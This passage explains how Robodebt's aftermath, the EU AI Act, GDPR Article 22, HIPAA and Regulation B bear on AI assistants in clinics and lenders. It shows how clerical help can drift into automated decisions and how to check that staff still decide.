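Robodebt also shows that repairing harm, explaining what went wrong and determining individual responsibility can happen years apart. In 2020, the government undertook to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission explained the failures three years later. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The anti-corruption commission's findings did not amount to criminal guilt, and it referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were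 inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The comparison with a clinic is limited, because Robodebt officials hid legal advice and an honest clinic may have nothing to hide. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are still useful. The Commission wanted people to have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, a plain explanation of how they work, and rules that independent experts can inspect. It also wanted warnings about vulnerable people never to expire automatically. The clinic should treat confidentiality flags the same way, keeping each one until somebody has checked with the patient, even though the assistant's own permissions should lapse unless somebody renews them. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms better protect individual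 rights but do little about the structural causes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, triaging patients in an emergency, and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, such as health care. Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it.

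Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before using such a system at their workplace. The deployer must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them in the listed uses.

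These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, but people generally keep safeguards such as the right to human intervention. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data. A token approval doesn't avoid Article 22. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities,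 the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a six-second approval without the letter would be hard to defend.

The AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt might well fall outside it, whereas Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, including a simple script.

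The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires most clinics to give each user of electronic patient records a unique identifier and to record and examine activity in the systems that hold those records. An assistant that works through a clerk's login undermines both requirements because its actions are recorded as the clerk's.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, either automatically or when the applicant asks. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Saying only that an AI assistant flagged the application would presumably not be enough either, so the lender has to know why the assistant flagged it.

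### When clerical help becomes a decision

A task that began as clerical work can become subject to these rules even if the assistant's login stays the same. For example, the clinic might handle applications for subsidised care on behalf of an EU public authority, and the assistant's part in that work might grow.

| What the assistant does | Who decides in practice | Likely position in EU law |
|---|---|---|
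| Copies income from payslips into the application | A clerk, who reads the evidence | A narrow clerical task, normally outside the high-risk rules |
| Sorts applications into complete and incomplete | A clerk, though incomplete ones may wait for weeks | Probably still preparatory |
| Recommends approval or refusal, and a clerk almost always agrees | Mostly the assistant | High-risk, and Article 22 may apply |
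| Sends a refusal if the applicant doesn't reply within 14 days | Nobody | High-risk, and Article 22 almost certainly applies |

The first two rows rely on an exemption in the AI Act for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, such as turning unstructured text into structured data or sorting incoming documents. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their health, finances or behaviour.

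The third row is the easiest to reach by accident. The clerk still has her job title and "Approve" button, but she has stopped reading payslips because the recommendations are usually right. In a related case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A clinic therefore can't assume it is safe because somebody else formally makes the decision.

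The same thing can happen at a lender. Its assistant first copies applicants' income into a form, then starts marking some incomes as "unverified". Overworked loan officers begin refusing every marked application, so the mark now works as a credit decision, although nobody designed it as one.

To check whether staff are still making the decisions, the process owner can ask whether anybody's treatment, money or job depends on the assistant's output before a person has looked at the evidence. She can also count how often staff depart from its recommendations. If they almost never do, she can plant errors to see whether staff catch them. Whatever she finds, she should get legal advice before the next gate.

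She should ask early, because repurposing a general assistant for a high-risk use can also change the clinic's legal role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the clinic can become the system's provider and take on the duties of its maker. Few clinics could manage these duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the rules.

The approval log is kept for safety, but it can also be used against the clerks because it records how long each of them takes and how many planted errors she misses. If the clinic has an AI system score the clerks from that log to decide who keeps a job, that is another high-risk use, and it breaks the clinic's promise about what the data was for.
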